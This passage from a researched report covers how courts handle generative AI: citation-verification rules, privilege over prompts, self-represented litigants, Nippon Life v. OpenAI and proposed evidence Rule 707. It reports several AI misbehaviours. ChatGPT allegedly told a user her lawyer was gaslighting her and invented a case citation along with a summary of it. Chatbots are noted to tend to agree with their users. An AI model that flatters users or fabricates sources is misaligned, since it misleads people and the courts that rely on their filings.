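A specific promise can also make fault easier to prove, as the Texas proposal shows. Texas's existing rule lets a judge punish a filing only if it is groundless, meaning it has no basis in law or fact, and the signer acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. A brief that cites invented cases for a correct statement of law, as Butler Snow's motions did in *Johnson v. Dunn*, is not groundless, so its author could avoid punishment. Under the proposal, failing to verify the citations would be enough for punishment.

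The wording is also stricter about verification. Signers would promise only "to the best of" their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry, that a filing is not groundless, but their promise to have verified its accuracy has no such qualification. A lawyer who believed that a case existed but never checked would break that second promise. The proposal also protects signers by requiring judges to presume good faith, keep any sanction proportionate, and either try lesser sanctions before contempt or dismissal or explain why those would not work.

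The Texas comment excludes disputes about the "interpretation, application, or persuasive force of existing authorities". That exclusion is sensible, because lawyers disagree in good faith about what cases mean, but a lawyer who cites a real case for something it never discusses could also call this an interpretation. A judge would probably reject that defence in an extreme example, such as the use of *Blackwell* in *Jakes v. Youngblood*. In closer cases the new promise may add little, which matters if misstated holdings are becoming more common, as the Fifth Circuit believes.

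Ontario's certificate is even narrower. Since December 2024, a written argument in its civil courts has had to include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied every listed authority is authentic. The rule responds directly to fabricated citations, which a filer can usually detect on CanLII. The signer does not certify that the authorities support the argument.

Other American states are adopting similar rules. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and can end a case over a violation, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Florida's highest court has also issued a rule, Rabb (2026) reported in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*.

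Federal Rule 11 does not mention AI, and changing it would take much longer than issuing a state or local order. A draft amendment goes through an advisory committee, public comment, the Judicial Conference (the policy-making body of the federal courts), the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress. An amendment first published for comment in August 2026 would normally take effect no earlier than December 2028. AI tools and filers' habits could change a lot by then, which is an argument for wording like Texas's, where the promise does not depend on the technology.

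### Barring AI from witness evidence

Some courts restrict AI more tightly in evidence than in legal argument because it may alter a witness's memory, which a clerk cannot look up like a citation. If a witness asks a language model to improve an account of a car accident, the model may add a plausible detail or turn a hesitant recollection into a confident one. The witness may then adopt the new version without noticing.

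New South Wales has gone furthest in restricting AI use. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 bars using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements), witness statements and other evidence, according to Cowell Clarke's *Using generative artificial intelligence in New South Wales courts*. Witnesses must state that they have not used generative AI. Experts need the court's permission to use it for a report, according to KordaMentha's *Do no Harman* (2024). The Law Society of NSW welcomed the note in *Supreme Court AI guidance to safeguard justice*, which warned of "the contamination of witness statements with material not properly in evidence".

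The note took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales, the state's middle-tier trial court, adopted it from the same day in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). The Local Court of New South Wales, the lowest tier, followed on 12 January 2026 in its *Practice Note*. The legal publisher By Lawyers reports that the state has also amended its procedural rules to match, adding rule 35.3B on affidavits.

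For written legal argument, the New South Wales judges chose certification instead. Authors may use AI but must confirm in the document that the cited authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. A separate rule bans anyone from entering confidential information into a generative AI tool if it is under a suppression order, or if an opponent provided it on the understanding that it would be used only in that case.

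A judge usually cannot tell whether AI wrote a witness statement, so the ban depends heavily on witnesses telling the truth about it. The required statement about AI use gives the opposing lawyer something to ask about in cross-examination. The ban also prevents witnesses who write poorly or are working in a second language from using AI to help with wording, which could benefit them. The court has to weigh that benefit against the risk that the help changes the substance.

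England may adopt milder rules. In January 2025 the Civil Justice Council set up a working group, chaired by Lord Justice Birss, to decide whether lawyers need special rules for AI. Its main proposal is to have lawyers declare that AI has not generated the content of trial witness statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation on Use of AI*. The group's general principle, quoted in Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, is to require declarations where AI has generated "evidence on which the court is being asked to rely". The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the group suggested lawyers' existing duties may be enough for legal argument, such as the written outlines barristers submit before a hearing.

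The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and Weightmans expected the final report later in the year (*Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*). The proposals cover documents that lawyers prepare, so they would not apply to self-represented litigants, the largest group in the known American cases.

### Relying on existing duties

The American Bar Association, the main national body for American lawyers, follows the approach that the Fifth Circuit chose in 2024. Its ethics committee's Formal Opinion 512, published that July, applies long-standing professional duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and how much they need to check its output depends on the tool and the task. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from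 what users type. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if AI has made the work much faster. The opinion is advisory, because each state makes its own binding rules for lawyers.

Several Texas courts also rely on reminders. In May 2025 the federal trial court for the Southern District of Texas issued a standing order cautioning lawyers and self-represented litigants against using AI without checking its output, according to Bloomberg Government. A state-court order, Texas Courts' *Standing Order on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a heading that places the duty on the lawyer or litigant, "Not The Computer". Filers don't have to attach anything to their briefs under such an order, so the judge learns nothing from it about an individual brief. But the order makes it harder for a filer to plead ignorance, which matters when the judge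 decides how much to blame the filer for a false citation.

California is writing AI into its professional rules through new comments on existing duties, as its Supreme Court requested in August 2025. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers six rules. The comment on candour would have lawyers verify before filing that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which is broader than the Texas proposal. The comment on confidentiality would treat typing a client's secrets into an AI tool as revealing them if this creates a substantial risk of misuse. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and lawyers would have to instruct their assistants on its use.

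These comments are still drafts. The State Bar took public feedback until 4 May 2026, revised three of the six proposals, and took more feedback until 6 August. According to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page, a further round is open until 12 January 2027. Even once adopted, a comment in California helps to interpret a rule but cannot itself be the basis for discipline.

The court had also asked the State Bar to consider agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticizes the draft rules for never using the term. The duty to verify still applies to agents because it covers any tool, but it is easier to apply to a finished brief than to an agent that chooses search terms, discards cases and drafts the argument. A lawyer who verifies every citation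 in the finished brief will not notice a helpful case that the agent found and dropped, and the draft rules give little guidance on how much of the agent's earlier work to review.

California also regulates its courts' own use of AI. Under rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which took effect in September 2025, a court that lets its staff or judges use generative AI must have a policy on it. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to check for and correct false output, and must prohibit them from entering confidential information into public tools. The rule covers court staff, and it covers judges when they do administrative work. A separate, non-binding standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. Neither would necessarily have prevented the order in Kyra's case, because a party's lawyer drafted it.

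### Evidence on compliance

Breaches of a disclosure rule are hard to count because a filer who hides AI use looks the same as one who never used it, unless someone notices a mistake the AI made. Nearly all known breaches therefore involve incorrect output, and nobody can tell from them how many filers hide AI use when the output is accurate.

Some lawyers ignore the rules or do not know about them. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer relied on an AI tool, cited non-existent cases and did not make the declaration that the Federal Court had required for more than a year. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge found invented cases in a lawyer's written argument about five months after the province began requiring certificates of authenticity. Law firms' own rules can fail in the same way, as they did at Sullivan & Cromwell.

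The rules may still prevent some errors despite these failures, because a filer who reads a certificate and then removes a false citation leaves no trace in the record. Random samples of filings would help show whether the rules work, as they would with penalties. A court with a disclosure rule could also compare error rates in filings with and without a declaration of AI use, to learn whether a declaration is a useful warning or mainly a sign of a careful filer.

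### When an opponent can obtain prompts and outputs

A declaration reveals at most which tool a party used and where. The instructions a user types, or prompts, can reveal far more, including the weaknesses the party was worried about. Two protections in American law may keep prompts and the AI's answers from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, but an opponent can obtain some of these documents by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

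Lawyers' own prompts have the firmest protection so far. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) describes two copyright cases in California, *Tremblay* and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which courts treated lawyers' prompts as work product. The reasoning is that the choice of questions reveals the lawyer's strategy. When a party writes the prompts, protection depends much more on the facts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026). Two federal judges reached opposite results on such prompts on 10 February 2026.

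*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should not read them.

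Rakoff rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege mainly because Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered sufficient on its own. He added that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He also held that Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers later. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

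In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing her employer without a lawyer in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case, including her prompts. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request. It came 18 days after the deadline for exchanging information, and he thought the material was irrelevant or not worth the trouble of producing. He also held that it was work product, because the federal civil rule protects what a party prepares for litigation as well as what a lawyer prepares.

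Warner had not lost work-product protection by using ChatGPT. A party can waive privilege by sharing a privileged communication with almost any outsider, but waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and told the company that its "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate".

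The National Law Review argues that the two rulings are compatible, because *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and changing either fact would change the analysis. The argument is more convincing about direction from a lawyer, since Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use. A more private version of Claude would still not have been a lawyer, and Rakoff did not rely on the privacy terms when he rejected the claim of work product protection.

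The better explanation for the different results is that Warner represented herself, so the thinking behind her prompts was the only legal strategy on her side. The judges do disagree about whether to protect the work of a person who has a lawyer but prepares alone. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier Manhattan ruling that had protected such work, while the rule Patti applied mentions the party and makes no exception for one who has a lawyer. Patti's view also carries less weight than it seems to, because the missed deadline was enough to defeat most of the company's motion.

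Later decisions have mostly followed Patti. In June 2026 a Texas business court reviewed a company's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that sharing information with the chatbot had not waived protection, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The judge had a firmer legal basis than Rakoff did, because the Texas rule expressly covers material prepared "by or for a party". Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* notes that the judge still ordered the company to disclose some related material.

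In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado employment case, the court protected a litigant's AI-assisted analysis but made him name any AI platform into which he had put confidential information. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court also barred putting confidential material into consumer AI tools unless the provider has agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it. The disclosure requirement is useful here because the opponent wanted to know where its information had gone, and can largely learn that from the platform's name.

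Jones Walker calls *Heppner* "the lone outlier", but all these rulings come from trial courts, which do not bind one another. Until appeals courts settle the question, a client with a lawyer takes a risk by discussing the case with a public chatbot. A judge who suspects false authority can investigate more directly than an opponent can, by ordering the lawyer to explain how AI was used, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Whiting*.

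Expert witnesses may get less protection, because the other side is entitled to test how an expert reached an opinion. In a suit between the Conservation Law Foundation and Shell, a magistrate judge ordered disclosure of the AI prompts an expert had used. Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* calls the order the first of its kind. The foundation objected, and on 3 June 2026 District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold until he could review it (Twigger, 2026).

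## People who use AI instead of a lawyer

Sohyon Warner, whose ChatGPT prompts the Michigan court protected, is one of a growing number of people who go to federal court without a lawyer. AI may let someone who cannot afford a lawyer write a document they otherwise couldn't, while it saves a lawyer time on a document the lawyer could have written without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a North Carolina bankruptcy court recognised in *In re Bryant* (2025) that self-represented litigants stand to gain the most from AI for this reason.

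People who use AI instead of a lawyer are the least able to check what it produces. Most have no paid case-law database, no legal training and no colleague to read the draft, all of which a lawyer at a firm usually has. They can often use a free database to find out whether a case exists, but someone who has never read a court opinion may mistake a dissent, or the losing side's argument, for the ruling. In *Mitchel v. Stellantis Financial Services* (2025), a federal court in Virginia observed that AI tools make it easier for self-represented litigants to draft "voluminous pleadings" and more likely that those pleadings contain hallucinations.

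Over the past year, self-represented litigants' share of the known American false-authority cases has stayed near 60%, which is much larger than their share of federal lawsuits. Comparing the two shares would exaggerate their error rate, because the known cases also come from state courts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party.

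### Whether AI has brought more people to court

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Between the 2005 and 2022 fiscal years, an average of 23,210 cases a year had a self-represented party. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that figure covers the roughly eight months since the federal fiscal year began in October, filings were running slightly ahead of the 2025 pace.

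Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. All but six states had more cases with self-represented litigants in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT, so a local cause, such as one court's new policy, cannot explain the growth.

The evidence does not prove that AI caused the rise in self-represented litigants' share of cases. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so researchers cannot compare courts with and without it. The share did not rise until the 2024 fiscal year, about a year after ChatGPT's release. That delay is consistent with gradual adoption, but also with anything else that changed in 2024 and 2025. Shah and Levy mention demographic shifts and changes in legal-aid funding as other possible causes.

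They look for stronger evidence by dividing case types into "simple" ones, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and "complex" ones, such as patents. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex group, as one would expect if AI mainly helps with drafting. But the simple group consists of the types in which self-representation was already common, so the same percentage growth in both groups would raise the share much more there. Their figures on docket entries, the individual filings and orders in a case, suggest this happened. Dividing the growth in entries per court by the growth in entries per case implies that self-represented cases rose by about 88% in the simple group and 80% in the complex group.

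*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar overall rise in self-representation across about 2.8 million filings, and more convincing differences between types of case. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff grew by more than seven percentage points in civil rights, hardly changed in intellectual property, and fell in immigration and Social Security. If people had simply become less willing or able to pay lawyers, the increase should have been more even across case types.

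Both studies also looked for AI-generated text in the complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are rare. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and underrepresents those of people without lawyers, so the share among self-represented litigants may be higher.

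Cohen-Sasson scored self-represented plaintiffs' complaints on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. After subtracting the share that scored as high before ChatGPT, he estimated that 13.9% of complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI drafting. The average number of self-represented plaintiffs' cases per quarter rose from 4,152 before ChatGPT to 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. Even if every complaint with signs of AI drafting came from someone who would not otherwise have sued, AI would account for only about two-fifths of the increase. The true share could be larger, since the method doesn't detect people who use a chatbot for advice and write the complaint themselves, or smaller, since some of the AI users would have sued anyway.

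### How these cases end

Complaints with signs of AI drafting look more professional but do worse in court. Cohen-Sasson compared them with other complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed after ChatGPT's release, in civil rights cases and a category of other claims under federal statutes:

| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
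| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, since only 47 of the AI-style cases had a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, though it covers only cases that have already ended, and weak cases tend to end first.

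Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations. AI may add citations where a complaint needs specific facts, which federal judges rely on to decide whether a claim is plausible. Cheap drafting may also encourage people to file weak claims they would once have dropped. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could convince someone that a poor claim is a good one. The data cannot show which of these explanations apply, and only the first would mean that AI made a given complaint worse.

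Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among cases that finished within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from about 20% to 23%, while clear wins stayed below 1%. The two results are compatible, because a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in 13.9% of complaints would raise the overall rate by only about one point.

Whether this counts as better access to justice depends partly on the measure used. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is "still very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win. But if more people file and the success rate stays the same, more people succeed. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days grew from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Court records do not show what the plaintiffs received, but some probably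 got money or another remedy they would not have gotten without suing.

The people who benefit may not be the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% after it.

### More filings and more to check

The new cases also generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries in 54 federal districts and found that self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. With more cases and more entries in each, the total number of entries in self-represented cases in the average court was 158% above its earlier level.

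A reader cannot tell which citations are false without checking them, so the work grows with the total number of citations. If citations grew as fast as docket entries, a court that used to receive 1,000 from self-represented litigants would now receive 2,580. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 430 hours instead of 167. To keep the number of false citations from rising, the error rate would have to fall by 61%, for example from 6.57% to about 2.5%. Docket entries are only a rough guide to the number of citations, because they include judges' orders and scheduling notices, but AI-style complaints also contain more citations per page.

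Opponents bear much of this work. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in 2025. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, also written for employers, argues that AI keeps weak cases alive longer. Shah and Levy's data do not support that claim, since the share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days has not changed. Defendants' costs can still rise because they have more to answer in the same period.

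### Leniency and equal treatment

Since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), US federal courts have read complaints from people without lawyers generously and overlooked many technical defects. Judges have had to decide whether this leniency, which covers clumsy drafting, should also cover citations to invented cases.

Some courts begin with a warning. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals declined to punish a self-represented man for citing invented cases, but warned future filers that it might not be so lenient again. Other courts impose the same kinds of penalties that lawyers face. In *Allen v. Casper* (2026), according to Baker Donelson, a federal court in Illinois fined a self-represented plaintiff $1,500 under Rule 11 for a 112-page brief that relied on fictitious cases. Judges can also strike a filing, which removes it from consideration, or dismiss the case.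 A federal court can require someone who keeps filing baseless papers to get permission before filing again.

The case for leniency rests on what a person could reasonably have done. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances". A tenant with a phone has fewer ways to check cases than a law firm with Westlaw, and may not know that a chatbot's cases need checking. A fine is also unlikely to deter someone who cannot pay it, and dismissal can make them lose a valid claim.

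One argument for treating self-represented litigants and lawyers equally is that an opponent spends just as long searching for an invented case no matter who cited it. That opponent may be a small landlord or a former spouse with little money. Courts also cannot impose professional discipline on people who aren't lawyers, so excusing self-represented litigants from Rule 11 would leave little to discourage carelessness.

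Ignorance is a good reason to reduce a punishment, but a weaker reason to make the opponent pay for the mistake, and it stops being an excuse after the first warning. A court could therefore warn a first-time offender and strike the false material, then order the person to pay the opponent's costs if it happens again. Limits on future filings suit the few people whose main offence is filing too much, and they work even when someone has no money. But they can also delay a genuine claim, so a judge should impose them only when there is a record of abuse.

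### Who may act as an advocate

Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789. They may instead hire a licensed lawyer, but they generally cannot have an unlicensed friend argue for them.

On 26 March 2025, Jerome Dewald tried to have an AI avatar argue his appeal in an employment dispute. He had no lawyer, and a New York appeals court had allowed him to play a video of his argument. The video opened with a younger man greeting the judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was his lawyer, and Dewald explained that he had generated the man with AI. She stopped the video and rebuked him for not telling the court beforehand. Dewald, who had hoped the avatar would speak more fluently than he could, then argued the appeal himself and later apologised.

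The judges objected to the concealment, so the episode does not settle whether a litigant may openly use a synthetic speaker. A person can already read out a speech that AI wrote, and an avatar that recites a fixed script adds only a face and a voice. An avatar that answers the judges' questions would be making the argument itself, and the litigant could not check its answers before the judges heard them.

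Laws against the unauthorised practice of law also restrict help outside the courtroom. Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and giving legal advice, and the state requires a licence for both. In an 1841 decision rejecting a paper that an unlicensed agent had signed, the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing law protected the client from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), which recounts this history, argues that a friend who gave the kind of help ChatGPT gives would clearly break the law.

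### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

An insurer is now asking a federal court in Chicago to apply that law to OpenAI. The complaint, Nippon Life (2026), gives the insurer's account of events. Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon after it stopped her disability benefits, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT told her he was, and she dismissed her lawyers.

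Dela Torre then used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre added Nippon to a second lawsuit, which according to the complaint has included 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. Nippon identifies one fabricated citation, *Carr v. Gateway*, whose reference leads to unrelated cases. ChatGPT supplied a summary of *Carr* when the company asked about it.

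Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 for practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helping her abuse the court process. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argues that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argues that software cannot have the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require.

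Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors its use. It also points to OpenAI's own report on AI agents that hacked another company, which described the agents as knowing things and acting deliberately. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by promoting ChatGPT as a legal aid while calling it a mere predictor of words. But a tool, such as a printed guide to small-claims court, can be useful without intending anything. Nippon's better argument is that OpenAI's own knowledge and intent are what matter, though it would still have to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement. Nippon says OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring, but automated monitoring of a vast number of conversations is weak evidence that anyone there knew what Dela Torre had signed.

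The licensing claim has different weaknesses. Nippon relies on a law from the 1800s that bars unlicensed "persons" from practicing law. It did not invoke a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. These laws also exist largely to protect the person who receives the advice, but here the complaint comes from that person's opponent. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case, in which the question is whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT with adequate safeguards. That approach seems more useful, because a court could fault OpenAI for the cases ChatGPT invents without forbidding ChatGPT to explain the law. A broad ruling on licensing could lead AI companies to refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who have no other source of advice.

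The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's request had appeared by early December.

### Solving a legal problem and finding one

Nippon's complaint notes that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which is a passing score. People taking the exam are given the relevant facts and a legal question to answer. Dela Torre had to choose her own question. She asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was manipulating her, when she needed to know whether anything could undo the agreement she had signed.

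Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have the same limitation as the exam. Someone with legal training has already picked out the facts, put them in order and framed the question. They call answering such a question legal reasoning, and the earlier work of turning a client's story into one "lawyering". A model can improve at legal reasoning without becoming more useful to people who need help with lawyering. Lawyers would then gain more from better models than self-represented litigants, and the gap between them could widen.

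There is good evidence that untrained people struggle to draft legal claims. In an experiment that Lou and Shin cite, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, generally rated the lay claims lower, though some lay claims did well and some lawyers' claims did poorly.

There is less evidence on how models respond. Lou and Shin gave three OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams, then made the questions harder to read by adding a typing error every two to four words or surrounding the question with sentences describing scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. But the models were old and small, few people make typing errors that often, and irrelevant scenery is easier to ignore than an irrelevant grievance. The questions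 also included every necessary fact, while a real litigant may omit the one that decides the case.

A chatbot can ask about a missing fact, as a lawyer does in a first interview, but a multiple-choice test cannot measure whether it does. A better test would give the model a story like Dela Torre's and score whether it asks what she signed and, if her answer means she has no case, whether it tells her so plainly.

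## AI-generated evidence

AI now produces some of the evidence used to prove facts in court. A party may openly offer the output of an AI system, such as a facial-recognition match, and the judge has to decide whether the system is reliable. Or a party may offer a deepfake, a synthetic recording passed off as genuine, and the judge has to decide whether the recording is authentic. American evidence rules treat these as separate questions and set a much lower bar for authenticity than for reliability.

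### Experts who rely on AI

Under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert opinion, the party offering an opinion must show that it will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI to reach an opinion must pass the same test. Some states instead use the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method.

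Two state courts applied *Frye* to AI in 2024. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case, the defence wanted to show jurors phone footage that a video specialist had sharpened with AI software. Such software predicts what a clearer picture would contain, so jurors might have seen details that the phone never recorded. The judge excluded the enhanced version.

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his damages estimate but could not recall what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot the same simple investment question on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but a calculation with fixed inputs should give the same answer every time, and nobody could reconstruct the expert's Copilot check. The Advisory Committee on Evidence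 Rules (2025) cites both decisions as finding no general acceptance of the AI evidence.

AI can also put invented sources into an expert's work. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, to defend a state law restricting election deepfakes. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting the declaration, which cited two academic articles that do not exist. The federal judge excluded it and refused to let the state file a corrected version, although nobody disputed Hancock's expertise.

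In both *Weber* and *Kohls*, a named person had to answer for the AI's output. Cross-examination at trial can also make a witness answer for it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 governs the opinions of witnesses, so it may not apply when no expert testifies. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the example of a lay witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program and does not know how it works. That witness can testify to entering a photograph and receiving a name, but not to how often the program is wrong. A party may not even need the witness, because another federal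 rule allows a written certificate as proof that a machine produced a record.

The rule against hearsay probably does not close this gap. It keeps out many statements made outside court because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made them. The usual remedy is to bring that person to court for questioning, but a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program.

Some computer output doesn't need an expert. Investigators use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones, and a plain copy of someone's messages raises few questions of reliability. But an AI tool that infers the owner's key contact from those messages does the work of a human analyst. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee in May 2026 that a judge could currently admit that kind of conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

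### Proposed Rule 707

The committee considered amending Rule 702 to close the gap but decided against it, partly because the rule had just changed in 2023. In August 2025 it published a separate proposal, Rule 707, for public comment. The proposal required a party offering "machine-generated evidence" without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

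The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings on the proposed rule and received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 comments received by the February deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal, but it agreed to study a redraft different enough to need a new round of public comment.

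The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, to clearly exclude faxes, emails and plain copies of phone data. It writes Rule 702's four requirements into the new rule and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, which might include a driving distance from Google Maps.

To use a facial-recognition match under the redraft, prosecutors would first have to give the defence reasonable notice. They would then ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain to the judge how the program reliably produced the match. The draft's explanatory note suggests that the judge examine whether the training data represented people like the suspect, whether anyone had tested the program in similar conditions, whether the result could be reproduced, and whether independent researchers and the defence had enough access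 to evaluate the program.

Under the note, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its answer. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by offering validation studies, which test it on problems with known answers to measure how often it is wrong. In exceptional circumstances, convincing studies could replace the expert.

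A validation study has to be large to show that errors are rare. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 tests. The study also has to match the way the party used the system. Suppose a facial-recognition program wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons. A false match would be unlikely if the police compared the image with a single suspect's photograph, but if they searched a database of a million faces, they should expect about ten. Even if the program also found the right person, any one match would have only about a 1 in 11 chance of being correct, without other evidence.

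### Objections to Rule 707

Some critics think the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is trying to solve a problem that does not yet exist. A witness at a January hearing testified to having found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, also called the problem anticipatory and said judges could already require an expert when they needed one. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The two sides may partly be counting different things, since the witness's testimony concerned generative AI, while Rule 707 would also cover older systems such as facial recognition.

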